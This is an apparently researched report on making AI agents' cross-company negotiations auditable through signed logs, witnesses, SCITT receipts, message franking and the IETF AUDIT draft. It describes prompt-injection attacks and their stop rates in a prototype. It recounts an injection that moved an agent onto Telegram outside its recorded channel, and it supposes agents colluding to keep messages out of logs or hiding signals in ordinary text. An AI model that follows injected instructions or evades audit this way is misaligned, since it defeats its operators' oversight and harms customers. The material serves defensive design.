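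A witness handles only roots, sizes, signatures and proofs, so it can serve many competing companies without seeing their fares. If it adds the time to its signature, it also limits backdating. For example, an acceptance that the booking company invents at 12:40 can't appear under a root that witnesses signed at 12:21.

Certificate Transparency has relied more on multiple logs than on witnesses, and Chrome requires promises from at least two log operators. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the IETF formed a working group called PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures, which aims to make logging part of how an authority issues a certificate.

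### SCITT: a log for any signed statement

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF architecture that extends the idea from certificates to any signed statement. It was designed for supply chains, where a software company might sign a statement about what a program contains and submit it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against a published policy, adds it to its log and returns a signed receipt, which normally contains an inclusion proof. Anyone who later receives the statement with its receipt can check both without contacting the service.

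In the rebooking, the airline could submit a hash of its €180 offer to a logging service at witness.example and attach the receipt to the offer. The booking agent's server would refuse any offer without a receipt, as Chrome refuses an unlogged certificate. The airline could not then make a binding offer without logging it.

The SCITT receipt proves that the log contained the offer, but not that b.example delivered the offer to anyone. The log's operator could refuse entries or show different parties conflicting versions of the log. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose SCITT for agents' records and advise deployments that must withstand a compromised service to register records with several services and check that the results agree.

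### Bluesky's signed repositories

The Authenticated Transfer Protocol, which the social network Bluesky runs on, uses a different kind of tree. Each account has a repository of posts, likes and other records, stored in a tree that is sorted by record name. The root of the tree is signed with the account's key after every change. The hosting server usually holds that key, just as a mail server holds the key used to sign its users' mail.

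Sorting makes it possible to prove that a record is absent, by showing that the two records it would fall between are adjacent. But the proof covers only the current state of the repository, because users can delete posts and a new root doesn't have to link to the old ones. If the airline published its €180 offer in such a repository and removed it an hour later, the remaining records would still verify. To prove the offer had existed, an auditor would need somebody who had saved both the offer and the earlier signed root.

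Repositories are also public, so they suit posts better than fare negotiations. *WG Review* (2026) proposed an IETF group to write standards for the protocol, and the IETF approved the group between the March and July meetings. The protocol is a useful model for agent cards and other material that companies publish, but settling a dispute over private messages requires a log that nobody can shorten.

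### Comparing the two companies' logs

Suppose the airline and the booking company each keep a Merkle-tree log of only their dealings with each other. The auditor can then read either log in full without learning about other business. Every ten seconds, each company has witnesses sign the newest root of its log.

For each message, the sending server generates a salt, a fresh random value of 32 bytes, and sends it along. Both servers log the same fingerprint:

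```
fingerprint = SHA-256(salt + signed message)
```

As with redacted Matrix offers, the random value stops anyone who sees the log from guessing the fare. The receiving server also returns a signed receipt that quotes the fingerprint, and both servers log that too. Leaving out the receipts, the logs might look like this:

| Message | Fingerprint | Log at a.example | Log at b.example |
|---|---|---|---|
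| Request | 41c0… | 1, sent | 1, received |
| Offer of €180 | 9e0b… | 2, received | 2, sent |
| Acceptance | d27f… | 3, sent | Missing |
| Withdrawal | 5fb3… | 4, received | 3, sent |

The auditor can see from the fingerprints alone that the acceptance is missing from the airline's log. If the booking company holds the airline's receipt for d27f…, the airline received the acceptance and left it out of the log. If the airline had logged the acceptance and deleted it later, its next root would have failed the witnesses' consistency check.

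Without a receipt, the logs can't show what happened to the acceptance. The airline may have suppressed it, the network may have lost it, or the booking company may have logged it without sending it. The witnesses' signatures do show that the booking company had written the acceptance by about noon and didn't invent it the next morning.

Two parties who distrust each other can't fairly exchange a message for a receipt without a third party, because whoever sends second can take the other's part and withhold their own. The companies could agree that if no receipt arrives within ten seconds, the sender submits the message to the dispute service, which logs and forwards it, and that their contract counts this as delivery. The dispute service would see no messages when receipts arrive on time, and an airline would gain nothing by withholding one.

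The logs also help establish the order of messages, but their precision depends on how often the witnesses sign. Suppose the airline backdates its withdrawal by a minute, as in the Matrix room. The acceptance first appears under a root that witnesses signed at 12:00:10, while the withdrawal first appears under one signed at 12:01:10. That gap doesn't prove fraud, since b.example's server could have been slow, but the airline has to explain it. If the two messages crossed within a second, they first appear under roots signed at the same time, and the logs can't show which came first. Companies that need a single order could send every fingerprint to one shared log, but its operator would then have much the same power as the hub in Linearized Matrix.

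This scheme can't catch a message that both companies leave out of their logs from the start. Suppose the airline's agent offers the booking agent a €20 commission for steering the passenger to the more expensive flight. Neither company wants the passenger to find out, so neither server logs the exchange. The two logs still match, every proof verifies, and the auditor finds nothing. Certificate Transparency is less exposed to this problem because the browser requires the log entry and belongs to neither the certificate authority nor the website. When two agents collude, no third party between them requires their messages to be logged.

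To hide the offer of a commission, the companies have to decide in advance. Once both have logged the offer and witnesses have signed the roots, they cannot remove it, even by working together.

### Encryption, and what it hides from an auditor

Fingerprints keep messages out of the log, but the messages still pass through servers. In the earlier Matrix example, the dispute service's homeserver received a copy of every offer. If the dispute service also serves the airline's competitors, the airline may not want it to read the fares.

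Matrix offers end-to-end encryption, in which the sending device encrypts a message with a key it shares only with the other members' devices. The homeservers store and sign events whose text they can't read. The dispute service can still show who sent an event, roughly when it arrived and which events it links to, but not the text of the message.

The servers can still read each message's sender, room, time and approximate length, and normally the room's membership list. Anyone who obtained the dispute service's records could count how often the two companies negotiated, and perhaps guess from the timing of the messages which talks ended in a sale.

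The simplest way for the companies to give an auditor access to the content is to admit the auditor to the room as a member, whose device then receives the keys. The auditor can watch the negotiation as it happens and keep an independent copy, so there is no need to ask either company for anything later. But the auditor also reads about every passenger discussed in the room, including those who never have a dispute. An auditor who serves many airlines would hold all their prices, and a single break-in would expose them.

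The companies can instead disclose a message only when a dispute arises. The booking company gives the auditor the acceptance, its salt and an inclusion proof. The auditor recomputes the fingerprint, checks it against the witnessed root, and learns nothing about other messages. If the companies salted each field separately, the booking company could reveal the fare without the passenger's name.

With this method the company chooses what to reveal, so the auditor needs the full list of fingerprints and must ask about any that the company won't open. The log permanently shows how many messages were sent and when, even if nobody opens them. Both companies have to keep the messages and salts, because an auditor can't check the fingerprints without them.

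Matrix derives each message's key from the previous key, so a member who shares the key for the acceptance lets whoever receives it read that message and every later one in the same session. By default, a session lasts for up to 100 messages or a week. The booking company should therefore start a new session for each passenger, or disclose the message and its salt without the key.

### Proving what an encrypted message said

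A server could publish a fingerprint that does not match the encrypted message. For example, the airline's agent could send an encrypted offer of €180 while its server published the fingerprint of an offer of €240. Message franking solves this problem. Facebook introduced it in 2016 so that people could report abusive encrypted messages without the company being able to read their other messages.

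The sender's software draws a random key and calculates a tag, which is a keyed hash of the message. The message and the random key go inside the encryption, and the tag stays outside:

```
tag       = HMAC(random key, message)
encrypted = message + random key
visible   = tag
```

Facebook can't read the message, but it adds its own code over the tag, the sender and the time. The recipient's software decrypts the message, recomputes the tag and discards the message if the result differs from the tag it received. To report abuse, the recipient sends Facebook the message and the random key. Facebook recomputes the tag and checks its own code, so the recipient can't attribute a made-up message to the sender.

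Only Facebook can check that code, because it is made with Facebook's secret key. Federated servers could let others check too. In Matrix, each homeserver already signs every event, so its signature would also cover a tag placed beside the encrypted text. The booking company could later reveal the airline's offer to any auditor, who could check it against the signed tag. The random key serves the same purpose as the salt in the log. The only addition is that the recipient's software checks that the tag matches the message before accepting it.

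In 2018, cryptographers showed that a flaw in Facebook's attachment encryption let a sender craft a file that opened as one picture for the recipient and as another in the abuse report. The encryption method allowed two different keys to open the same data. Facebook fixed the flaw.

With franking, the sender loses deniability. In Facebook's version, a recipient can prove who sent a message only to Facebook, but with signed events a recipient can prove it to anybody, including a newspaper or a blackmailer, as happened with DKIM and the leaked emails. This is probably acceptable for offers between companies, but it is a serious drawback when a passenger tells an agent about an illness.

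### Agent Trust Infrastructure: a signed log in each organisation

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built and tested a system with a signed log for agents of different organisations. Each organisation runs a certificate authority for its own agents and exchanges that authority's public key with its partners. The organisations share no higher authority, so each vouches for its own agents much as a mail domain vouches for its users.

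For each request, software outside the language model verifies the agent's signature and certificate, and compares the agent's model, tools and standing instructions with the approved versions. It then applies fixed rules each time the agent uses a tool. One rule lets another organisation read records but never change them.

The log records each permitted action with the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool, and a hash of the input the agent gave the tool. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, and the organisation signs each entry with its certificate authority's key. The log omits refused attempts, although an auditor would often want to see them.

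Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations with five agents each and ran attacks on two of them. They tried 14 attacks in five wordings on five models, three times each, and a panel of models judged the results. The system stopped 84% of attacks with all the checks on and 43% without them. For the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, the figures were 80% and 40%. Normal tasks succeeded about as often with the checks as without them, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

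| Attack | Stopped without checks | Stopped with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Another model secretly replaces the approved one | 0% | 100% |
| An already processed transaction comes in again | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to mark a student as graduated | 15% | 71% |
| Hidden instructions in a document | 51% | 52% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the choice of attacks, since most of the attacks the system stopped completely had a check designed for them. The rules on tools worked less often because they match particular calls. For example, some models left out the transaction number, so the rule against repeats never applied. Hidden instructions got through as often as before.

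The simulation is also a weak test of dealings between companies, because all eight organisations ran inside one program. The only check on entry for a request from another organisation was whether the receiver had blocked the sender's organisation. The models were small or old, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so current models may refuse a different share of attacks unaided, though the checks in code don't depend on the model.

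In a separate test, the log revealed altered entries and forged signatures, but not the deletion of the last entries, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. The airline could therefore delete its log from the acceptance onward. A signed root that includes the number of entries would expose the deletion if a witness held it.

A bigger problem, as Nguyen and Husain point out, is that anyone who holds the organisation's key could construct a different history that also verifies. They are mainly concerned about a thief, but in the rebooking the key's rightful owner is the one under suspicion. Their log therefore protects a company against tampering by others but does little to stop the company from rewriting its own history. They suggest using independent witnesses, storing copies of the log's hashes outside the organisation, or keeping keys in protected hardware, but the prototype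 includes none of these.

### The IETF's AUDIT proposal

The log in Agent Trust Infrastructure doesn't yet record who delegated a task to whom. A proposal at the IETF called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) focuses on this problem. Kühlewind and Birkholz, of Ericsson and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, illustrate it with a case much like the rebooking. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user wants a refund but can't tell which of the three agents was at fault.

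Kühlewind and Birkholz distinguish auditing from ordinary logging. A typical log records an event such as "payment executed" without linking it to what the user wanted, who approved it or how the task was passed on. A log an agent keeps about itself is useful for fixing faults but can't convince a third party. They therefore want each participant to record its own part. An auditing service independent of the user, agent and tool would then sign the records and submit them to a transparency log.

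The draft has four types of record:

- Interaction records hold what the user and the agent said to each other, including approvals and refusals, and conversations between agents.
- Action records describe what an agent did, as seen at the service or tool where the action took effect.
- Delegation records show who gave which powers to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorisation transition records show each change in what an agent may do.

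All four have the same trace identifier, and each refers to the event that led to it. Each request carries both the identifier and the reference, in web headers or in the access token. An auditor could start with the airline's record of the €180 sale and follow the references back to the passenger's request.

Email and Matrix leave open what an agent was authorised to do when it acted, which a record of changes to its authorisation can show. Suppose the passenger allows the booking agent to spend €200 at 11:50 and lowers the limit to €150 at 11:59. The agent accepts the €180 seat at 12:00:04. An auditor who replays the changes in order finds that the limit was €150 at that moment and that the agent exceeded it. A token issued at 11:50 would still show €200. The passenger's change needs a trustworthy timestamp, though, or the booking company could redate it to after the sale.

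For conversations, Kühlewind and Birkholz favour a format called Verifiable Agent Conversations. It could hold the passenger's instructions, the agent's replies and, where the provider exposes it, the model's reasoning. Since this text is often confidential, the transparency log could store only a hash of it. The instructions and approvals are more reliable for an auditor than the agent's stated reasoning, which may not explain what it did.

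The draft also allows for attestation, which is evidence of which software made a record. Attestation could show that the approved version of the booking agent accepted the fare, and the transparency log shows that the record existed at a certain time, but neither shows that the agent's decision was sensible.

The September version added an arrangement closer to federated mail. Each agent can keep its own store of records and send copies to the other agent's store over their existing connection. The airline and the booking company would then hold each other's records, with no third party involved. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that this requires more trust in each company than an independent store does.

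They state that the proposal doesn't stop a service from refusing to record what happened, or all the participants from colluding. These are the one-sided and joint omissions described in the comparison of the two companies' logs, and a better record format doesn't remove them.

The trace identifiers also reduce privacy. Any company that receives one can see that a request belongs to a larger job, roughly how big the job is and who handled it earlier. Companies already use similar data from their own systems to profile accounts, and attackers use it to scout targets. In Flanagan's example, a traveller's agent looks for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer's knowledge. The airline needs to know very little of this.

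An earlier version of the draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), describes a partial remedy. When a request leaves the booking company, its server replaces the list of earlier participants with a code that only the company's own audit store can translate back. The airline then learns less about the passenger, but the auditor again depends on the booking company for the translation. If the company had also logged a salted hash of the list, it couldn't substitute a different list.

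In May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a session to form a working group that would define a common data model for the records and adapt existing standards for the rest. The IETF declined the request on 6 July but held the session at its November meeting in San Francisco instead. The IETF's agenda barred presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter, followed by questions to the room. It is not yet clear whether a working group will follow.

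## Who would join, who would dominate, and what would happen off the record

Signed logs and witnesses help an auditor only if both the airline and the booking company use them, and that depends partly on who else may join. An open federation accepts any organisation with a domain and a server, while a closed one admits only approved servers. Email is open, and operators can run Matrix either way.

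### Open federation and the large mail hosts

Open federation would let a new booking company write to an airline without asking anyone's permission. A spammer has the same freedom and can correctly sign messages from its own domain. Mail servers therefore also judge a sender's reputation, for example by how many people marked its earlier messages as spam. Twilio, which sends mail for businesses, says that each large mailbox provider uses its own proprietary formula and that their conclusions often differ.

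A new booking company has no reputation, so the airline's server might discard its acceptance even if it is correctly signed. Reid and colleagues point out that reputation systems need lasting identities, because an agent with a bad record can otherwise return under a new one. A new domain costs only a few euros, so server operators have a reason to distrust all newcomers, which favours established companies.

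Defending an open network also takes constant work. In September 2026, somebody created accounts in bulk on open federated social servers. IFTAS, which supports moderators of such servers, reported in *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026) that the attack changed several times within days and quickly overcame each countermeasure. One administrator's filter blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours. IFTAS asked administrators to exchange details privately in case the attacker was reading their posts.

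Many organisations pay a specialist to run their mail. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who’s Got Your Mail?*, tracked 93,538 domains that stayed on a list of the million most popular websites for four years:

| Who receives the domain's mail | June 2017 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| Microsoft | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| The five largest companies together | 40.1% | 49.0% |
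| The domain's own server | 11.7% | 7.9% |

UC San Diego's *Who's got your mail?* reports that more than a quarter of the self-hosted domains that switched went to Google or Microsoft. These figures count domains, not messages, and identify only the first company to receive the mail. Two of the top five companies, Proofpoint and Mimecast, filter mail and pass it on, so Google and Microsoft may store mail for more domains than these figures show.

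If two of these domains, picked at random, write to each other, the chance that Google serves both or Microsoft serves both is 0.285² + 0.108², or about 9%. The chance that Google or Microsoft serves at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.393)², or about 63%.

Federation appeals to auditors because each side keeps its own copy of the messages. When one host serves both sides, both copies are on the same company's machines, and that company may also hold both signing keys. Likewise, if one AI developer ran both the airline's agent and the booking agent, it could alter both records.

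*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a common measure of market concentration, to the MCP servers that agents reach over the internet. The index is the sum of the squares of all companies' shares. Login requirements on some servers blocked part of the analysis, so better security reduces what outsiders can measure.

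A large host also makes technical decisions for all its customers. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026) examined which mail servers support encryption in transit designed to withstand quantum computers. Some domains listed servers from both a company that supported it, commonly Google, and one that didn't, often Microsoft. A customer can't change this without moving to another host. If agents' messages went through a few hosts, those hosts would likewise decide whether signed receipts came into general use.

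Keys published in the DNS depend on DNS hosting, which is also concentrated. *Traffic Centralization and Digital Sovereignty* (2023) found that ten companies hosted the DNS records of about 30% of a million popular domains, although some 3,000 companies offered hosting. Any of these companies could in principle publish a false key for a customer's domain.

Matrix is also concentrated. Da Mutten (2026) states in *Homeserver Decentralisation Working Group Report* that the matrix.org server has a majority of the network's users, "nullifying the benefits" of federation. Partly because of the cost of serving them, the Matrix.org Foundation closed some of its bridges to other chat services. It is unclear whether the count behind that majority includes closed federations.

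Policy servers, which can block messages in the rooms that use them, could become another point of control. When the Foundation proposed them in *Introducing Policy Servers* (2025), it expected many rooms wouldn't need one. Three months later, jade.ellis.link's *Let's Talk About Policy Servers* (2025) reported only two known policy servers on the public network, one of them the Foundation's own. There are probably more now. Rooms don't have to use one, but if most agents' rooms used the same operator, that operator could hold up offers across a whole market.

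### Closed federation and the demonstration of October 2026

A closed federation can keep out spammers, set minimum rules for signatures and storage, and expel a member that breaks them. Governments have gone furthest with this model. On 21 October 2026, representatives of five public bodies held a conversation across their separate Matrix servers at a conference in Malmö, Sweden. Martin (2026), in *“Matrix, come here.” The world’s first cross-border government federation demo*, lists the arrangements:

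| Organisation | Server software | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| DINUM, the French government's digital agency | Its own development of Synapse | Filter on network addresses, and a border gateway |
| European Commission | Element Server Suite (ESS) Pro | None |
| NATO's Allied Command Transformation | ESS Pro | None |
| Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency | ESS Classic | Filters on addresses and countries, managed devices only, no file transfers |
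| The German state of Schleswig-Holstein | ESS Pro | None |

Each of the five organisations ran its own server, but four used versions of a server suite from Element, the company whose founders created Matrix. Much of the code beneath the French system also began at Element, so one flaw in that code could affect all five. This weakens Martin's argument, written for Element, that the five share a standard and not a supplier.

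A year earlier, Tchap's *Matrix French gov deployment* (2025) had set out France's conditions for connecting with outsiders. Tchap, the French public sector's chat service, has 17 homeservers and 665,000 accounts. It would connect only to trusted servers whose operators tied every user to a staff directory or a central login. Users could not choose their own display names, which would prevent the trick that fooled the agent Ash.

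A gateway would check each incoming request against a signing key saved in Tchap's settings, so an attacker couldn't get in by planting a false key elsewhere. Tchap's administrators could cut off outside traffic immediately during an attack. Outsiders could enter a room only if a Tchap user invited them and the room was open to external people, and they could never become moderators. Trusted partners were to gain access to public rooms later, which left an unsolved problem because people from untrusted servers might follow them in.

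*How can governments collaborate digitally* (Edwall and Spiik, 2026) describes how a pilot connecting the servers of two Swedish national agencies grew into work on governance, security, legal frameworks and long-term upkeep. On 4 December, the steering committee of eSam, a programme of 41 Swedish agencies, recommended Matrix for connecting its members' chat systems (Loynes, 2026, *Sweden's eSam formally recommends Matrix for chat federation*). eSam hopes to depend less on suppliers, but the recommendation doesn't oblige any agency to switch.

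The Malmö demonstration showed that separately run servers can exchange messages across borders. It used demonstration environments that ran on the same infrastructure as the real services. The recording of the demonstration and the talk about it lasts only 14 minutes (Franssen, 2026, *Bridging private federations across borders*). The participants were people, not AI agents, and all of them wanted it to work. None of them had a reason to backdate a message or withhold a copy, as an airline in a dispute might have.

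Competing AI developers would also have to decide who controls admission. If the largest developers controlled it, they could keep out start-ups, so an independent body with published criteria and an appeal process would be safer. Newcomers could begin with limited rights, as guests do on Tchap, perhaps with a cap on the value of the deals their agents may make.

### What would draw rivals in, and what would keep them out

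Settling disputes is probably the best reason to join. A shared record could settle the passenger's claim without two legal departments arguing over separate logs, and could clear a company whose agent did nothing wrong. Insurers might charge less for agents that leave such a record. Large customers could require one in their contracts, and regulators could also require it. Google and Yahoo pushed bulk senders to adopt DMARC by threatening to refuse their mail, and a large airline could likewise threaten to refuse unsigned offers.

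The benefits are unequal, however. The airline already has the passenger's money and controls the seat, so it may be better off if a dispute lacks good evidence. Its signatures would mostly be evidence against it. Companies in a strong position may therefore join only under pressure from the law or from customers they need to keep.

Trade secrets are another obstacle, since even encrypted messages reveal how much business two companies do. An archive of past negotiations would also help a rival study how an agent bargains. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent, especially one more capable than its counterpart, can find a flaw in the other agent and build a strategy around it.

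Companies would have to pay for servers, storage and staff, and look after keys for years. A small company would probably hire a host to do this, which would increase concentration among hosts.

A company that depends on the channel also risks losing access to it. *A week in Matrix* (piegames, 2026), a moderator's account, describes a user who suddenly could not enter a community's rooms. A search for the user's name found nothing because the ban applied to the whole domain, apparently a one-person server. The ban came from a block list that somebody else maintained, and the entry gave only "spam" as the reason. A booking company in that position could lose access to several airlines at once without knowing whom to ask.

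Competition law limits both what members may share and whom they may exclude. Rivals can break EU law by exchanging planned prices, even if they never agree to fix them. Two airlines that sell through the same booking company should therefore use separate rooms and logs, so neither sees the other's offers. Competitors may generally agree on a technical standard if the process is open and others can use the result on fair terms. But if the biggest developers shut out a smaller one without good reason, it could complain to the competition authorities.

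### The case for contracts or a single platform

An airline and a booking company that trade every day may not need a federation. Their contract can require both to sign every message, keep it for seven years and take disputes to a named arbitrator. It can also define what "accept" means in a message, which no messaging protocol does for them. Courts already enforce contracts, and the companies can begin next month without waiting for a standard.

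Separate contracts between every pair of providers are difficult because so many are needed. Among n providers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 providers would need 190 contracts and 200 would need 19,900. Standard terms would reduce the work, but once all the providers have accepted the same terms for signing, storage and delivery, they have most of a federation. With separate contracts, an auditor also gets different kinds of record when a booking passes through several companies.

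A central platform would avoid that problem and could do more than a federation. It could put all messages in one order, pause each deal long enough for a person to cancel it, and monitor the whole market for suspicious price movements, which no single participant can see. For this reason, Reid and colleagues assign many of their controls to whoever runs the shared environment.

Even if independent witnesses checked its log, the operator could refuse a message, shut out a competitor or raise its fees. Reid and colleagues also cite a warning that identity systems are prone to vendor lock-in. An agent that left the platform might lose its verified identity and its reputation.

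Contracts are probably enough for a few large companies that trade regularly. A platform suits a market that needs a single order of events and can agree on a neutral operator. Federation is better when many companies deal with each other occasionally and none will accept a rival as the operator.

### Conversations outside the recorded channel

None of these arrangements records conversations held elsewhere. US financial firms have to keep their business messages, but many employees discussed business on their own phones through WhatsApp and text messages. In December 2021, regulators fined JPMorgan $200 million. In September 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) imposed another $1.1 billion in penalties and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission $710 million. ThinkAdvisor's *16 Firms Must Pay $2B Over Text Message Violations* (2022) puts the total at $2.01 billion. The firms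 the SEC penalised had failed to keep most of the messages in question.

The law firm Reed Smith (2023) reported that in many of the SEC's investigations, nearly everyone whose messages were sampled had used an unapproved channel to some extent. Offenders at the 26 firms the SEC penalised in August 2024 included supervisors and senior managers (Finextra, *SEC penalises 26 more firms over WhatsApp communications*), so some of the people responsible for enforcing the rule were breaking it.

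The SEC counts 95 such cases and $2.3 billion in penalties from fiscal year 2022 onwards, a total that overlaps with the earlier figures. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the agency's current leadership objects that these cases identified no direct harm to investors. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the SEC is now considering changes to brokers' record-keeping rules. The objection has some force, but investigators can hardly find harm in messages that nobody kept. The SEC made a similar point in 2024, noting that missing records deprive its investigations of evidence.

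Agents are easier to confine than bankers in that their operator can control every network connection they make. But a counterpart can lure an agent to another channel, a failure that Reid and colleagues call "substrate escape". The security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated it with hidden instructions that made an OpenClaw agent add a new chat connection. The agent then answered messages from the attackers' bot over Telegram. In the rebooking example, the airline agent might suggest continuing at another address "for a faster reply".

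Reid and colleagues recommend that operators let an agent connect only to services on an approved list and treat any address from a counterpart as text, not as an instruction. They also recommend testing whether the agent can combine its permitted tools to bypass the list. These precautions protect a company whose agent makes a mistake, but they don't help when both companies want to keep an exchange out of their logs.

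The companies' contract could provide that promises made outside the channel aren't binding. An unrecorded offer of €180 would then be worthless to the booking agent, which would have good reason to insist on a recorded one. This works for offers that somebody may later want to enforce. The clause would make no difference to a secret understanding to keep fares high, because the parties wouldn't rely on a court to enforce it.

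### Higher prices without any messages

Companies' pricing agents may not need to talk to each other to keep fares high. Suppose two airlines compete for 100 passengers, each seat costs them €150, and both charge €240. Each sells 50 seats and earns €4,500. If one cuts its fare to €230 and the other doesn't react, it sells all 100 seats and earns €8,000. If the other matches the cut at once, each sells 50 seats and earns €4,000. Software that can observe fares and react within minutes may learn that cutting fares lowers profits and that rivals often follow an increase.

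This has probably happened already with simpler software. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% after algorithmic pricing arrived in markets with two or three competitors. The programs had no explicit way to communicate. They did not use language models, but agents that do have also converged on high prices in simulations.

A complete and accurate record of messages between the two airlines would contain nothing about this. Agents could also hide signals in ordinary text, and a signature would preserve the words without revealing the signals. Competition law generally allows companies to respond independently to each other's prices, so even an investigator who found the pattern might struggle to prove an offence.

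The recorded channel could still provide a different kind of evidence, because the signed offers that each airline sends to booking agents form a dated list of its fares. An authority that obtained these lists from several airlines could check whether fares rose together without a matching rise in costs. Reid and colleagues propose monitoring whole markets this way, with automatic pauses when a suspicious pattern is detected. Rival airlines should not have access to the same data, because it would help them match each other's prices.

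### Reading records made at machine speed

If the booking company's agents conducted 100,000 negotiations a day with 12 messages each, reading every message for 30 seconds would take 10,000 hours, or a full working day for 1,250 people. So ordinary programs would have to do most of the checking. They can compare each accepted fare with the passenger's limit, look for acceptances without a receipt, and pass the exceptions to a person.

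An auditor can also read a random sample, though rare problems require a large one. If one negotiation in 1,000 contains an unauthorised promise, a sample of 1,000 negotiations has a 37% chance of missing the problem. With 3,000, the chance falls to about 5%. The auditor should choose the sample after witnesses have signed the logs, so that the companies can't alter the selected conversations.

Language models could read far more messages than people can, but hidden instructions meant for the booking agent might also mislead the model reviewing the message, especially if both use the same underlying model. A person should therefore check the conversations that the reviewing model flags and some of those it passes as harmless.

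Even a prompt reader may be too late to stop a sale. Reid and colleagues recommend a delay before important transactions become final. The airline could hold the seat for ten minutes while a program checks the passenger's limit and a person reviews any exception. Agents would lose some of the speed that made them attractive, so companies would probably reserve the delay for expensive or irreversible deals.

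US stock markets have faced the same problem of who should run and read such a record. Automated trading played a part in the flash crash of May 2010, when share prices briefly lost roughly $1 trillion. Regulators took almost five months to publish their account. In 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build a consolidated audit trail, a database of orders across the exchanges. SEC chair Paul Atkins is now considering scrapping the system in its present form and giving the agency direct oversight of trading, according to Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool*. Before its first dispute, a federation of AI providers would need to decide who may read its records and who pays for the work.
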